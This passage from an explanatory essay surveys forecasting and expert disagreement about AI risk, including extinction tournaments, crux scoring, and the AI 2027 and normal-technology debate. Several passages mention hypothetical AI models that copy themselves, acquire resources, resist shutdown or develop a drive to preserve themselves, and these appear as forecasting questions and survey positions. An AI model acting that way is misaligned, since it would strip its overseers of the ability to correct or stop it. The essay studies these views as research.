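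It is also unclear which answer a pro-immigration researcher should want. A commenter on the blog post observed that some libertarians favour immigration partly because it might reduce support for social programmes, while many left-wing academics hope it won't. Only the left-wing academics have a motive to find a positive effect on that support.

Teams also had to submit a plan before running their models, which should have made it harder for anyone with such a motive to try many and keep the one they preferred. But many of the plans left out important details, so teams could still make choices after seeing some results.

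The experiment is therefore weak evidence that politics influences research, and much better evidence that competent researchers can get very different answers from the same data for other reasons. The 2022 analysis left 95% of the total variance in the numerical results unexplained. Breznau and colleagues attribute this to many small decisions that researchers hardly notice making. A large gap between two AI forecasts could have the same cause, even when the forecasters also disagree about politics.

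### Politics in published economics

In ordinary research, economists choose their own topics and data, which gives politics more ways to have an effect. In *Political Language in Economics* (2024), Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu started with economists whose politics were visible from records such as campaign donations, and trained a statistical model to predict those politics from phrases in the economists' published papers. They then used the model to estimate the politics of other economists. Borjas and Breznau note that the language of the papers was correlated with their authors' partisanship.

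Jelveh and colleagues also compared the predicted politics with the papers' numerical estimates, and found that the estimates tended to favour the policies of the author's side. One of the quantities they examined is how strongly high earners reduce their reported income when taxes rise. Economists call this an elasticity, and it has a large effect on tax policy. In a standard formula, the top tax rate that raises the most money is

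*top rate = 1 / (1 + a × elasticity)*

where *a* depends on how income is distributed among the rich and is about 1.5 in the United States. An elasticity of 0.2 gives a top rate of 77%, and an elasticity of 0.5 gives 57%. Both elasticities are plausible, so a modest political influence on the estimate could support very different taxes.

The correlation doesn't establish that politics came first. An economist who finds that high earners barely react to taxes has a good reason to vote for higher taxes. Economists also choose their fields partly by politics, and different fields use different methods.

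A randomised experiment avoids the problem of which came first, the politics or the result. In one described in Evonomics, about 2,400 economists from 19 countries read 15 quotations and said whether they agreed. The researchers randomly varied the famous economist named as the source of each quotation, and found that the supposed source's political leaning strongly influenced the answers. This is good evidence that economists' judgments depend on more than the content of a claim. But agreeing with a quotation takes a few seconds, and an economist might be more careful when estimating an elasticity. It can also be reasonable to give some weight to a source's record.

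Reviewers' politics may affect which results get published. Borjas and Breznau describe a 1975 experiment by Abramowitz and colleagues, who sent psychologists one of two manuscripts that differed only in their findings about student activists who had occupied a campus building. Left-leaning reviewers rated the manuscript higher when the activists had greater well-being than other students. In 2022, Finseraas and colleagues similarly found that Norwegian researchers thought more highly of the same research design when its conclusion suited the liberal left.

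### Political experts and their accuracy

None of this research checked predictions against what later happened. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did so for political experts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). From the 1980s to 2003, he collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions offered three possible futures, such as a rise, a fall or little change, and the experts gave each a probability. On average, they did worse than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends.

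Experts on the left and on the right were about equally accurate. Their style of thinking, which Tetlock measured with a questionnaire, predicted accuracy better than their politics did. Tetlock borrowed terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, calling people who explain most things with one big idea "hedgehogs" and people who draw on many ideas and doubt all of them "foxes". The foxes' probabilities were closer to how often events happened. Hedgehogs with extreme views did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialities.

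Politics could have affected the forecasts even though left-wing and right-wing experts were equally accurate. Suppose a left-wing expert gives a 70% chance to a recession after a tax cut and a 30% chance to a recession after a rise in the minimum wage, while a right-wing expert gives the opposite probabilities. If both recessions happen, the two experts get the same score, although each was more optimistic about their own side's policy. Tetlock's finding is therefore compatible with the evidence from Kay and colleagues that party affects growth forecasts. It mainly counts against the idea that one side is generally better at forecasting.

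The finding about hedgehogs may apply more directly to AI, because many of the best-known AI forecasts are long-range predictions by specialists with one strong theory of how the technology will develop. Tetlock also found that hedgehogs were more willing to explain away their failures, for instance by insisting that only their timing was wrong. That excuse is harder to make when a forecast includes a date and a probability.

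## Experts and superforecasters try to resolve their disagreement about extinction

Tetlock scored his political experts by waiting to see what happened, but nobody can yet do that for forecasts of human extinction by 2100. In 2022 he and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters spent four months giving each other their best arguments about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Neither group changed the other's views much. The following spring, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI for an adversarial collaboration, a study that people on opposing sides carry out together to test or explain their disagreement.

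### The 2022 tournament

The tournament had 169 participants. The institute's full report lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reverses these numbers. Thirty-two of the experts specialised in AI, and the rest in nuclear, biological, climate or general long-run risks. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and in which many people worry about AI.

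Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then joined mixed teams, and finally saw other teams' reasoning. The organisers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good written explanations.

The medians for AI below come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), the report on the 2023 collaboration. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave the figures for all causes in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

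| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| At least 10% of people die within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |

In the AI rows, "experts" means AI experts. Their median forecast for extinction by AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. For a catastrophe from any cause, the experts' median was only about twice as high. The groups therefore disagreed most about AI and about the most extreme outcome.

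The numbers are more useful for comparing the groups than for measuring the risk. Karger said in the interview that researchers don't know how to collect reliable forecasts of very unlikely events. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities, so the wording probably affected them less, but the tournament didn't test this.

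Participants also forecast whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. The median superforecaster gave this a 2.75% chance and the median AI expert 25%, but only five AI experts answered. Hadshar also reports that 23 AI experts answered the same question in a survey the institute ran after the tournament. Their median was 5%, compared with 3% for superforecasters, so most of the gap disappeared with more experts. The survey offered no reward for accuracy, and its answers weren't always consistent. The median superforecaster gave growth above 15% a 3.8% chance by 2070 but only a 3% chance by 2100, although the second period includes the first.

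### Rewards for predicting other people's answers

An organiser can't pay people for accuracy about 2100, because the payment would come too late to influence them. For its long-run questions, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Tetlock 2022) recommended such measures for questions whose outcomes can't be checked. If the experts' median for some risk is 3%, a participant who predicted that the experts would say 4% earns more than one who predicted 15%.

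The method assumes that working out the answer is a careful person's best way to predict what other careful people will conclude. It also discourages exaggeration, since someone who wants to alarm the public gains nothing by overstating how alarmed everyone else is.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this on questions whose answers they could check. They randomly divided forecasters into three groups, rewarding the first for predicting other forecasters' answers, the second for accuracy, and the third for neither. The first two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than the third.

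That is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but the method can't correct a mistake that everyone shares. If the true risk is 1% and all participants expect the others to say 10%, the best way to earn the reward is to say 10%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, people in the tournament who predicted others' answers well also tended to be more accurate on short-range questions. It is unclear whether the same is true of long-range questions.

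### Eight weeks with the other side

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for worrying about AI, while others thought the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. The adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023 gave the two groups of forecasters more time with each other.

The institute recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament (nine superforecasters and two experts). All of them had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% and explained their reasoning well. It also chose 11 concerned participants, whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned participants.

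Everyone forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The question covered both extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", in which the population stays below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The sceptics began by reading essays on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with outside experts. The two sides then argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when the discussion became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other side. On these calls, they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds about the larger question. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. They turned 33 of these into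 questions for ten-minute forecasts, and four into questions that took about an hour each.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. The sceptics' arguments had little to do with this small shift. Three of the six said they had become more hopeful because governments and the public were taking AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

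Forecasts also varied widely within both groups. The most worried sceptic's final forecast was 2%, much closer to the 2.4% given by the least worried member of the concerned group than to the typical sceptic's forecast.

The definition of existential catastrophe did not cause the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, a disaster that could leave billions alive. The median forecast was 32% among the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics.

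### How to score a crux

A good crux is a question whose answer could change someone's mind and has a reasonable chance of doing so. Proof that an AI was planning to kill everyone would alarm any sceptic, but whether such proof will appear by 2030 is a poor crux for someone who is almost certain it won't.

To score a crux, a forecaster estimates how likely the answer is to be yes and how likely catastrophe would be if it were. The forecaster's probability of catastrophe after a "no" can then be calculated, because a consistent forecaster's current probability must equal the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by how likely each answer is.

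*belief now = chance of yes × belief after yes + chance of no × belief after no*

Suppose Carla thinks there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe. She also thinks there is a 40% chance that testers will find by 2030 that an AI model can copy itself and resist shutdown, and that this finding would raise her estimate to 25%. If testers don't find this by 2030, her estimate must fall to 16.7%, because 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 16.7 ≈ 20. If she said it would stay at 20%, her estimate today should be 22%.

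Rosenberg and colleagues define an answer's "value of information" as how much it is expected to change one person's belief. Carla's belief would rise by 5 points or fall by 3.3, an average change of 4 points. The researchers express this value as a percentage of what the person would learn from finding out for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Their examples fit entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, calculated from the person's belief.

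*uncertainty = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)*

At 20%, Carla's uncertainty is 0.722. It would be 0.811 after a "yes" and 0.650 after a "no", for an expected value of 0.715. The answer therefore removes about 0.007 on average. The oracle would remove all 0.722, so this crux is about 1% as informative. At least half of the participants in each group had a question that was at least 5–10% as informative as the oracle. For example, a question would be about 5% as informative for a person at 25% who has a 20% chance of falling to 6.2% and otherwise rises to 29.7%.

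A second score, the "value of discrimination", measures how much an answer would change the gap between two people's forecasts. Suppose Dan, a sceptic, gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance. He thinks there is a 1% chance that the testers will find those abilities, which would raise his forecast to 1%. Dan is nearly sure the answer will be no, so he expects Carla to fall to about 16.7%. Carla thinks there is a 40% chance that Dan will rise to 1%. Each expects the gap to narrow because the other will move. If they agreed on the chance of a "yes", the expected gap would equal today's, so a crux can bring two people closer on average only if they disagree about how likely a "yes" is.

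The strongest crux of this kind, similar to the one in the example, was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The typical pair of opponents started 22.7 percentage points apart, and Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow this gap by about 5% on average, to 21.5 points. Karger said that the sceptics thought such a finding had about a 1% chance of happening, and that it would raise their forecast from 0.1% to about 1%.

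A sceptic who starts at 0.1% can't logically expect their estimate to change much, because if they saw more than a 10% chance of it ending up above 1%, their current estimate would have to be above 0.1%. The 5% also refers to a single question. Several alarming findings together might close more of the gap, but the researchers did not ask about combinations.

Most of the best cruxes were useful for only one side. The concerned group would learn most from progress in preventing misalignment and from whether major powers went to war, while the sceptics would learn most from new lethal technologies and from AI systems that sought power in harmful ways. AI's near-term economic effects and many advances in its abilities were weak cruxes for both groups, so they would probably still disagree about extinction even if economists settled how much AI will add to growth by 2030.

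### Agreement about the next thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both expected AI to outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked how likely AI is to cause at least one of three very bad outcomes in the next thousand years: extinction, a halving of the population by AI whose goals conflict with people's, or a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The sceptics put the chance at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

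The two groups seem to have disagreed mainly about timing. The concerned group thought most of the danger would come before 2100, while the sceptics thought it was spread over the whole millennium. The median date given for AI replacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

But the thousand-year question covered a different set of outcomes as well as a longer period. A sceptic might give a probability of 30% because widespread misery is possible in the year 2800, while still thinking extinction almost impossible. To find out how much of the agreement comes from the longer period, the researchers would need to ask about the same set of outcomes by 2100, or about extinction alone over a thousand years.

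Many sceptics did not find their own low forecasts reassuring. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. The two groups may therefore have disagreed less about policy than about the probabilities.

### Why neither side moved

The evidence is mostly against the simplest explanation for the disagreement, which is that the two sides didn't understand each other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists were close to what the other side had written. For example, both groups said the sceptics' case rested on how hard it is to kill everyone and on how many things would have to go wrong. However, the researchers judged the match themselves and did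 not directly ask participants whether the other side had understood them. In their comments, some participants complained of misunderstandings.

Different priors explain more of the disagreement. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other species when people arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. People with such different starting points can still disagree widely after long, honest discussion, just as Ana and Ben stayed far apart after updating correctly on the same evidence.

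The sides also disagreed about who had to prove their case. The sceptics saw catastrophe as the result of a long chain of events, so that if five things must all go wrong and each has a 30% chance, the risk is 0.24%. Some of the concerned group instead saw survival as the chain. If five things must all go right and each has a 90% chance, the risk is 41%. Both calculations are correct, and evidence about any single step doesn't show which description is better. The sceptics also gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems, so the same argument could be strong evidence for one side and almost none for the other.

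Recruitment helps to explain why the gap was so large. The institute chose people who disagreed, so 20% and 0.12% are not estimates of what experts and superforecasters in general believe. Selection may also have affected the tournament, where about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in extinction. The experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to extinction from other causes, such as nuclear weapons and biological threats. They may believe that the world is generally fragile, which could have led them to study these risks. But recruitment can't explain why people who understood each other's arguments kept their views for eight weeks.

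Group loyalty is harder to measure. During the tournament's discussions, the standard deviation of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, while that of the nine AI experts who answered rose by 35%. The superforecasters may have learned from each other or felt some pressure to agree. In the 2023 collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that people would take such a change as a sign of important new evidence, though deference to friends and colleagues would produce the same answer.

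The best evidence of motivated forecasting comes from the tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that people who strongly believed in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts over the long range but not the short range. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they didn't risk being embarrassed by the result.

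The pattern fits that explanation, but someone who honestly expects AI to become dangerous only after 2040 would also make moderate short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. The overestimates of other people's views are harder to explain this way, since participants were rewarded for accuracy. Even so, people commonly assume that others think as they do, even when they have no wish to persuade. Different priors and standards of evidence probably explain more of the failure to converge than loyalty or motive does.

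### What the collaboration achieved

Adversarial collaborations fairly often end without agreement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some of the last group said they had learned when each side's theory holds. Those scholars could often run an experiment together, but no experiment in 2023 could show what AI will do by 2100.

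The AI collaboration still narrowed down what the disagreement is about. It gave good reason to doubt that more reading and discussion would close the gap. It also identified four long-term questions on which the groups' expectations differ:

- how long AI will take to surpass people by a wide margin in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
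- whether killing everyone would still be hard for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

Researchers can work on each of these separately. The third, for example, depends partly on facts about food, disease and remote settlements that have little to do with AI.

The project also recorded participants' conditional forecasts. A participant who wrote in 2023 that a particular finding would raise their estimate tenfold can't easily call that finding irrelevant once it arrives, whereas Tetlock's hedgehogs could explain away a failed forecast afterwards. Most of the crux questions will have answers by 2030.

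Open Philanthropy helped choose the participants and what the sceptics read, which could have given the concerned side an advantage, but the sceptics barely changed their forecasts. As with the economic survey, its funding may have influenced the choice of subject more than the results.

### How the early forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* report shows that both groups underestimated AI's progress, superforecasters more than experts. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

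| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The median expert had expected the Olympiad result in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035.

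Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much this should raise trust in the experts on the speed of AI progress. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65, but that assumes the outcomes were independent. The same rapid improvement in language models drove all four, so the correct combined ratio is probably much closer to 4 than to 65.

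The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic and the experts were further off. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. One possible reason is that specialists tend to expect a lot from technology in their own field, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended recent trends, much as Tetlock's political experts had.

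The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between the two. The most accurate participants were about as worried about extinction as the least accurate. The superforecasters' errors on AI are a good reason to discount their later dates for advanced AI, but they are much weaker evidence about whether such systems will kill people.

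### Forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts that the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel made between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The panel is the institute's regular expert panel, but it also includes superforecasters and members of the public.

Superforecasters were less worried than experts about extinction, but not about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, compared with medians of 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Both experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely to come before 2035 as after. They most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as the causes.

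An event that kills 50 people is very different from one that threatens humanity. The panel also considered an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The table gives the median expert's forecasts for two scenarios from Karger and colleagues' economic survey.

| AI catastrophe by | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
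| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The forecasts for 2100 are close to those from the 2022 tournament, when superforecasters put the chance of a similar catastrophe at about 2% and AI experts put it at 12%. The median expert's forecast now varies with the speed of AI progress by about as much as the two groups differed then. Panelists explained that rapid progress would leave less time for laws and institutions to adapt. The institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for this question, so it doesn't show whether the gap with superforecasters has closed.

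Experts and superforecasters also gave the same median forecast on a question related to society's response, one of the four long-term disagreements from 2023. Both groups put the chance at 50% that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The institute did not count this as a "yes" because the models were already public.

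The groups have also switched order on timelines. In 2022, the median superforecaster expected advanced AI in 2060 and the median AI expert in 2046. In the panel's survey of April and May 2026, the median superforecaster expected AGI in 2047 and the median expert in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. These dates don't show how far either group has moved, because the panel has different members and the 2022 question set an easier test, which included passing as human in a two-hour conversation and quickly learning an old video game. But superforecasters as a group no longer expect advanced AI much later than experts do.

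## The authors of "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" compare their views

Unlike the forecasters who put numbers on their disagreement about extinction in 2023, two groups of writers with equally different views of AI's future tried a written exchange. In April 2025, *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), described a scenario in which AI overtakes people within about three years. Twelve days later, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. By November, members of both groups had published a list of 11 points of agreement.

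### A fast scenario and a middle forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, runs the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*. He wrote the scenario with the blogger Scott Alexander, the forecaster Eli Lifland, the Center for AI Policy founder Thomas Larsen, and the Harvard student Romeo Dean. The nonprofit gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. In September 2025 it reported a grant of $1.44 million from the fund and $3.05 million from private donors.

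Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton, where Kapoor was a doctoral candidate. They wrote their essay for a free speech institute at Columbia University and name no funder in their acknowledgements.

Both groups have something to lose by changing their minds. The AI Futures Project depends on donors, who may give more if they think AI is dangerous. According to Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, one member of the project's team also works at a venture capital firm that invested early in Anthropic. Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter after their essay and are expanding the essay into a book, according to their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

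*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI becomes a "superhuman coder" in March 2027 and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of mental work, follows by the end of the year. Inference Magazine's review calls the assumptions behind the March date overly aggressive. The scenario was also faster than its authors expected. When they published it, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can do virtually everything people can was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were 2031. By November 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2030, Lifland's to 2035 and Larsen's to 2033.

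In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He also acknowledged that adding detail makes a story less likely to come true. The sceptics about extinction reasoned similarly when they judged a long chain of events unlikely.

Narayanan and Kapoor tried to describe the median outcome, though they gave no probabilities, while "AI 2027" presents a fast scenario. Comparing the two texts directly therefore makes the disagreement look larger than it is. It is still large, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

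### What each forecast depends on

The scenario in "AI 2027" depends on AI taking over AI research. Suppose AI triples the speed of research, so that a year's progress takes four months, and each year's worth of progress triples the speed again. The next year's worth would take about six weeks and the one after that about two weeks, so three years of progress would fit into six months.

If each round also needs six months of use in hospitals or factories before anyone can learn what to improve, the same three rounds take two years, and faster research can never bring that below 18 months. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument. They separate inventing AI methods from developing products and from deciding to use them, and think the last two stages will limit the pace however fast the first becomes. The AI system AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving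 cars needed more than two decades for a similar cycle of practice and improvement, because mistakes on real roads kill people. Electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Many of the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues also expected slow adoption.

The groups also disagree about how well people will be able to control AI. Kokotajlo's team expects most methods of control to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people using AI tools will remain about as capable as AI alone in most areas, and that more and more jobs will consist of supervising AI.

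### Eleven points of agreement

In July 2025, Larsen and Kapoor attended a two-day workshop with Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic. The participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted an essay, which Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen revised until they thought it represented their views. The magazine Asterisk published it on 12 November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The essay uses "strong AGI" to mean AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply.

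| What they agree on | What they still dispute |
|---|---|
| 1. Before strong AGI, AI is a normal technology | Kokotajlo's group thinks this may stop being true somewhat earlier |
| 2. Strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal | Whether it will come that soon |
| 3. AI may beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | How much benchmark scores reveal about real work |
| 4. In 2029, AI may still fail at tasks like booking a flight, and strong AGI probably won't have arrived | Whether developers will fix such failures within about ten years |
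| 5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether it will soon matter more than any earlier technology |
| 6. Nobody has solved the problem of misaligned AI | Whether other controls could be enough for strong AGI |
| 7. Current AI must not control critical systems by itself | Kokotajlo's group might allow it later, after rigorous proof of safety |
| 8. AI developers should be open about safety and accept independent audits | None stated |
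| 9. Governments need the expertise to follow AI's development | None stated |
| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | None stated |
| 11. A rapid, secret leap in AI's abilities would be dangerous | Whether automated research could produce one |

The first two points are conditional, and they show that much of the dispute is about the arrival of strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if it arrives within a decade, their view will have failed. Kokotajlo's group accepts that until AI gets close to that level, it will spread gradually and workers will probably be able to move to other tasks.

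Most of the remaining differences are about facts rather than values. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can't build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from long experience in the real world. Kokotajlo's group sees today's systems as early signs of strong AGI.

The list leaves out the policy question on which the two views conflict most, whether governments should limit who can obtain powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most such limits, including bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They argue that limits would concentrate power in a few companies and leave society exposed if one safeguard failed. They prefer resilience, which means preparing hospitals, power grids and other systems to withstand attacks and accidents. They also admit that open models could make a superintelligence harder to control, so the disagreement depends partly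 on whether one expects superintelligence.

Another part depends on values. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone could accept or reject that principle whether they share Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast or expect superintelligence by 2030.

Both camps support measures such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but their agreement has had little effect on policy. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay for the Knight Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that the US federal government had still taken no concrete action on these measures.

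### What probabilities would have added

Some of the agreement may exist only in the wording. Both groups wrote in their joint essay that strong AGI would "probably not" arrive before 2029, but Kokotajlo's group agreed "only barely". That wording fits both someone with a median of 2030, who might put the chance at 45%, and a sceptic who might put it at 1%. The word "possible", which they used for AI beating experts on existing benchmarks, covers an even wider range of probabilities.

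With probabilities, they could also have scored their forecasts. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If strong AGI arrives before 2029, the forecaster who said 45% scores 0.30 and the one who said 1% scores 0.98. If it doesn't, they score 0.20 and 0.0001. Judged by the joint essay's wording, both would get the same credit or blame.

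The adversarial collaboration on extinction measured the gap between its two sides and estimated how far specific discoveries would narrow it. The written exchange produced a shared definition of strong AGI and a list of policies that both sides could support, neither of which a table of probabilities would provide. The authors agreed on the definition after finding that different uses of the term had caused much confusion.

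Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object to putting probabilities on catastrophe. They argue that a sound probability needs either a record of similar past events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker, and that AI risk has neither. The objection is reasonable for extinction by 2100, but much weaker for whether an AI can reliably book a flight in 2029, because forecasters can practise on questions like that and learn how accurate they are. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend adversarial collaborations. Adding a probability from each author to the joint essay's first five points would have taken little effort and made the text far more useful in 2029.

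### The "missing quadrant"

A year after the joint essay, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announced a nonprofit research organisation called STABL. They place views of AI on two scales: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the obstacles to that change. They argue that many heads of AI companies, and some of the industry's strongest critics, are high on the first scale and low on the second, while people who mainly want to protect existing professions and rules are low on the first and high on the second. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves high on both.

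Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and others reply that clinical trials take years. They accept this reply but also want to ask how trials could become faster.

The chart helpfully separates two questions that people often combine, but it favors the people who drew it, because it shows everyone outside their corner as overlooking something. Kokotajlo's group could fairly answer that it has considered the obstacles and expects AI to overcome them.

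The emphasis has changed since 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the original essay that the speed of progress in AI methods was "not directly relevant" to AI's effects on society. STABL's first research question is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the work of improving AI. Kapoor and colleagues now expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still expect people and organisations to set the pace of social change.

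Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has also moved from prediction towards policy. It describes its second major publication, *AI 2040*, as an account of what it thinks should happen instead.

### Do other experts divide the same way?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for similar camps among AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who answered rated nine statements about AI and said how well they knew certain technical terms.

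Respondents who expected AI to remain a tool without goals of its own were more likely to think that anyone could switch off a misbehaving system and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Field calls this combination of beliefs the "controllable tool" view. On the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, and researchers should worry about catastrophe.

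These correlations between statements don't show that experts fall into two separate groups. 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth of respondents must therefore have agreed with both statements, although Field assigns them to opposite camps.

Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety. One term in the survey was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of respondents knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature.

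That explanation is possible, but there is little evidence for it. The correlation between knowing this term and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Including safety researchers in the sample would also produce some correlation, because they know the terms and worry more. Most of them came from the fellowship that funded the survey. Field randomly gave respondents one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology, and found no clear difference between the groups in how their views changed. If ignorance were the main cause, the warnings might have had more effect, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

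The safety terms also came from one side's literature. Field didn't ask whether the worried experts knew how long factories took to adopt electric motors, and they might have been the ones with gaps in their knowledge if the quiz had covered the history of technology.

### Arguments on a podcast

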